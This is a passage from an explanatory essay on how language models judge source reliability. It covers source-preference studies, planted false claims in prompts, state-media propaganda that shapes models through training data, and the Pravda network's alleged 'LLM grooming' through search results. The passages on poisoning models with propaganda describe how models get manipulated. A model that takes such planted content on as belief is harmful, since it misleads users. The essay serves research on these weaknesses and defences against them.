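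In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used sources of obviously different quality. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, plus rambling tracts with no named source. They labeled each document with its supposed web address or as unknown, and instructed the model in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources.

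The test has three tasks. In one, only an unreliable document answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should report the reliable one. The last asks for a factual summary that uses nothing from the unreliable document. The table shows error rates for some of the pairings:

| Task and sources | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini |
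|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore 4chan | 99.5% | 90.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Choose *Britannica* over 4chan | 10.3% | 18.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Choose *Britannica* over Reddit | 27.7% | 40.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Summarise *Britannica* without 4chan | 19.7% | 45.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o is from May 2024, Llama 3.3 from December 2024, and the other three models from spring 2025. None of the models tested succeeded consistently. But the three newer ones, which reason at length before answering, rarely chose the worse source when a better one contradicted it. They failed mostly when the bad source was the only one that gave an answer. OpenAI's o3 almost never chose 4chan over *Britannica*, but it repeated 4chan's figure 99% of the time when no other document gave one.

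When asked directly, all the models could identify the better sources. In one example from Ahdritz and Kleiman, Gemini planned to treat a fan fiction story with caution, but then included a grant programme from that story in its summary. This suggests that the models have information about the reputations of these sources but often fail to use it.

Some of the errors are less serious than they look, because the choice task counts "I don't know" as wrong. In a version with real news articles, each model saw a Reuters report and an article from an unreliable site that disagreed about an invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, but most of that came from declining to answer, which it did in 22% of cases, so it seldom chose the unreliable version. Llama 3.3's error rate of 43% is more worrying, since choosing at random between the two versions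 would be wrong half the time.

### Preferences for real outlets

Experiments with invented newspapers can't show what models have learned about real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content, attributed to different outlets or journals, and asked which was better. The models came out between July 2024 and April 2025 and were mostly small. The only commercial ones from OpenAI were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano.

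The larger models had strong preferences among sources and mostly agreed on the ranking. Their preferences also depended on the subject, often sensibly. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. This is encouraging because it means models can treat a source's name as a sign of expertise in a particular field, not only of prestige.

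Other changes in context altered the preferences with less justification. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle. Some models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. Models' direct rankings of sources often differed from their choices between articles.

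Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article on each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without editing the articles changed which articles the models selected. The models selected right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

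Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten open corpora that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that the counts did not match these rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This is good evidence that a simple count of that phrase doesn't explain the rankings, but it doesn't test how often each outlet appears in the training data overall. The counts also include both praise and criticism, so a thousand articles accusing an outlet of violating journalistic standards would raise its count and presumably lower its reputation.

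### Medical contradictions and the wording of a claim

Documents on the web don't always come with a source the model recognises, so it may have to judge them by content. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, collected 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Scientific evidence supports one answer in each case. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 with no document, with one, and with both. The table gives accuracy:

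| Model | No document | Correct one | Incorrect one | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

Always answering "no" would score 73.5%, so the models' unaided scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o did better with two contradictory documents than with none, so it could often identify the correct one. But reversing their order lowered its score by 13 points, even though the order has no bearing on which document is medically correct.

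An incorrect document lowered every model's score in the table, partly because the prompt told models to answer from the document they received. Further training on expert text did not consistently make models harder to mislead. Meditron3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training, resisted incorrect documents much better than the original. But a medical version of Qwen2.5 7B was easier to mislead than its original. When both saw only the incorrect document, the medical version's accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original.

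The phrasing of a false statement also affects whether models accept it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) put false statements into prompts in 19 forms and checked whether models accepted them. They used Llama 3 models from 2024 and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models from 2025, and tested each model only on facts it answered correctly without the false statement. Models were more likely to accept a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, when it was phrased as a command ("Remember that..."), written in formal prose or attributed to a reference work, and less likely when it was phrased with "might be" or "My brother believes".

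Much of this resembles how people respond to confidence and authority, but not all of it is misplaced trust. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more effective forms, and a model that then answers "London" may only be answering within the premise. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models hold more knowledge and so have stronger prior beliefs, which would fit the earlier finding that models rely on memory for facts that appeared often in training.

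Newer models still have trouble acknowledging disagreement. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two small OpenAI models from 2026, and Qwen3-32B, from 2025. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and found that 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Asking for balance changed this share by at most about two percentage points, and a stronger request made Qwen3's answers slightly worse. The models often stated disputed claims without the qualifications that would reconcile them with the sources, but the score doesn't measure which sources they trust.

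### From prompts back to training

Pretraining may have taught these models which authors are reliable, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that this can happen. But a model's preference for some sources in a prompt could also have other causes.

A model can learn a source's reputation from what other people write about it. Thousands of pages describe *Britannica* as a reference work and 4chan as a place for jokes and provocation, and a model trained only on those pages could still rank *Britannica* as more reliable. A model might also learn *Britannica*'s claims more readily during training because they tend to agree with other text. Only this second process would help it form true beliefs from a mixed corpus, but researchers can't distinguish the two processes with a test that names the source in the prompt.

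Training after pretraining can also change which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one that Meta had trained to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, although both had the same pretraining.

Direct evidence also shows that models can treat a claim one way in a prompt and another way in training. In negation neglect, for example, warnings worked in a prompt but not in fine-tuning. Similarly, hedging a false claim with "might be" made it less persuasive in Du and colleagues' prompts, but fine-tuning on documents that gave a claim a 3% chance of being true still produced strong belief in it.

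Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that ordinary pretraining is part of the problem, because it rarely presents two accounts of the same event side by side with their sources identified. They suggest that adding web addresses might help, which remains a reasonable guess.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

A more direct way to connect a model with its corpus is to start from its answers, as Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did in 2023 in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the correct answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around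 ten thousand.

Questions about frequently mentioned facts might just be easier, so the researchers also trained a smaller model on a corpus without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is evidence that the documents mattered. These models are now very old, and later ones know far more rare facts. The method also counts only documents that support the right answer. It can show that a model lacks information about an obscure architect, but for a question about knuckle-cracking, researchers would also need to count the documents that say it causes arthritis.

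OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the open training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match an answer word for word, and returns them within seconds. A match means the model could have learned the words from that page, but it might have given the same answer without that page. The search also misses any source the model paraphrased, and it can't be used on models whose developers keep their training data secret.

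### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, tries to trace state propaganda from the training corpus to commercial models. It presents six linked studies, five of them about China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this text state-coordinated media.

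They first looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. As with planted falsehoods, a small share of a corpus can be a large share of the text on one subject.

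Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites, which had presumably copied or quoted the articles. Blocking official addresses would therefore miss most of the state media text. Labelling each page with its address would link much of that text to sites with no obvious connection to the state.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested for memorisation. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words, and checked whether they produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. This wording was therefore very probably in their training data.

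To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model with little Chinese in its original data. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

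When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on web text called China autocratic. The model trained on unscripted news denied this and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The comparison with unscripted news on the same events is the best part of the design, because it suggests that the government's scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models, because Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to outweigh the new articles, which were also added at the end of pretraining. A replication with Llama 3.1 makes the result less dependent on one model but doesn't remove this difference from commercial models.

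### The same question in two languages

If state media influences commercial models, its effect should be strongest in the language it uses. In the *Nature* article, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into a common language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

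The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them test more models:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the bigger difference. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

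The theory of mixed authors predicts something like this, because the language of a prompt is an unusually clear clue to who is writing. A model asked a question in Chinese should therefore give more weight to Chinese-language authors. In Llama 2, the effect also spread to other languages in proportion to how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. It was strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean.

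But the same prediction holds if ordinary Chinese speakers write more favourably about China than English speakers do. Censorship complicates this further by removing criticism that people would otherwise have published. The sixth study addresses the problem by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the media were less free, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. In countries with the freest media, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

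This is still a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone. I put most weight on the Llama experiment and the country comparison together. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, and the comparison shows the pattern it would produce. Neither measures how much of the difference in a commercial model comes from state media.

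The studies also measure favourability, not accuracy. Whether a leader has governed well is partly a matter of opinion, so a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

The OpenAI models in the article date from 2022 to 2024, but the pattern also appears in GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Good Authority, a political science website, describes an audit of that model covering 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power.

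State media may matter most in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and compares it with web data of the kind developers train on. In several languages with little text available, state media makes up a substantial share of all the text, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. The share could be higher in text about politics, as it was in Chinese.

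### The Pravda network: training or search

A dispute about Russian propaganda shows why it matters how a claim reached a model. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Few people read them, which led some researchers to suspect that the network publishes in bulk so that its claims reach language models through training data and search results, a tactic often called LLM grooming.

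In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Several linked to Pravda sites as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested four chatbots from 2024 or 2025 (ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2) and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mainly on narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute these references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little trustworthy material, and see little evidence that the network has manipulated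 the models themselves.

The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included leading questions, so its figure is closer to a stress test result than to what an ordinary user would see. The explanations also conflict less than they seem to. If a network publishes a claim nobody else discusses, it supplies nearly all the text on that subject, and a search engine will then return the network's pages whether or not anyone planned this.

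Neither audit is good evidence about training. A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot's search found the article, and a model never trained on Russian propaganda could produce the same answer. The other tests that put sources in the prompt suggest how this could happen. Models in the SMeL Test usually repeated a bad source when no better one was available, and Schuster and colleagues' models changed which source they favored when the same text appeared twice. A search that returns several copies of one article combines both conditions.

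Researchers could test whether a false claim came from retrieval or training by asking the same questions with search turned off. If the claim disappears from the answers, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, and the model finished training after the claim first appeared, it more likely came from training, though a leading question may also have prompted it. Comparing versions of the model trained before and after the claim appeared would help rule that out.

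The two routes also need different remedies. A developer can block a website from search results within a day, and the change affects every later answer. Removing what a model learned in training is much harder, and blocking the original sites would not remove copies that other websites had already published.
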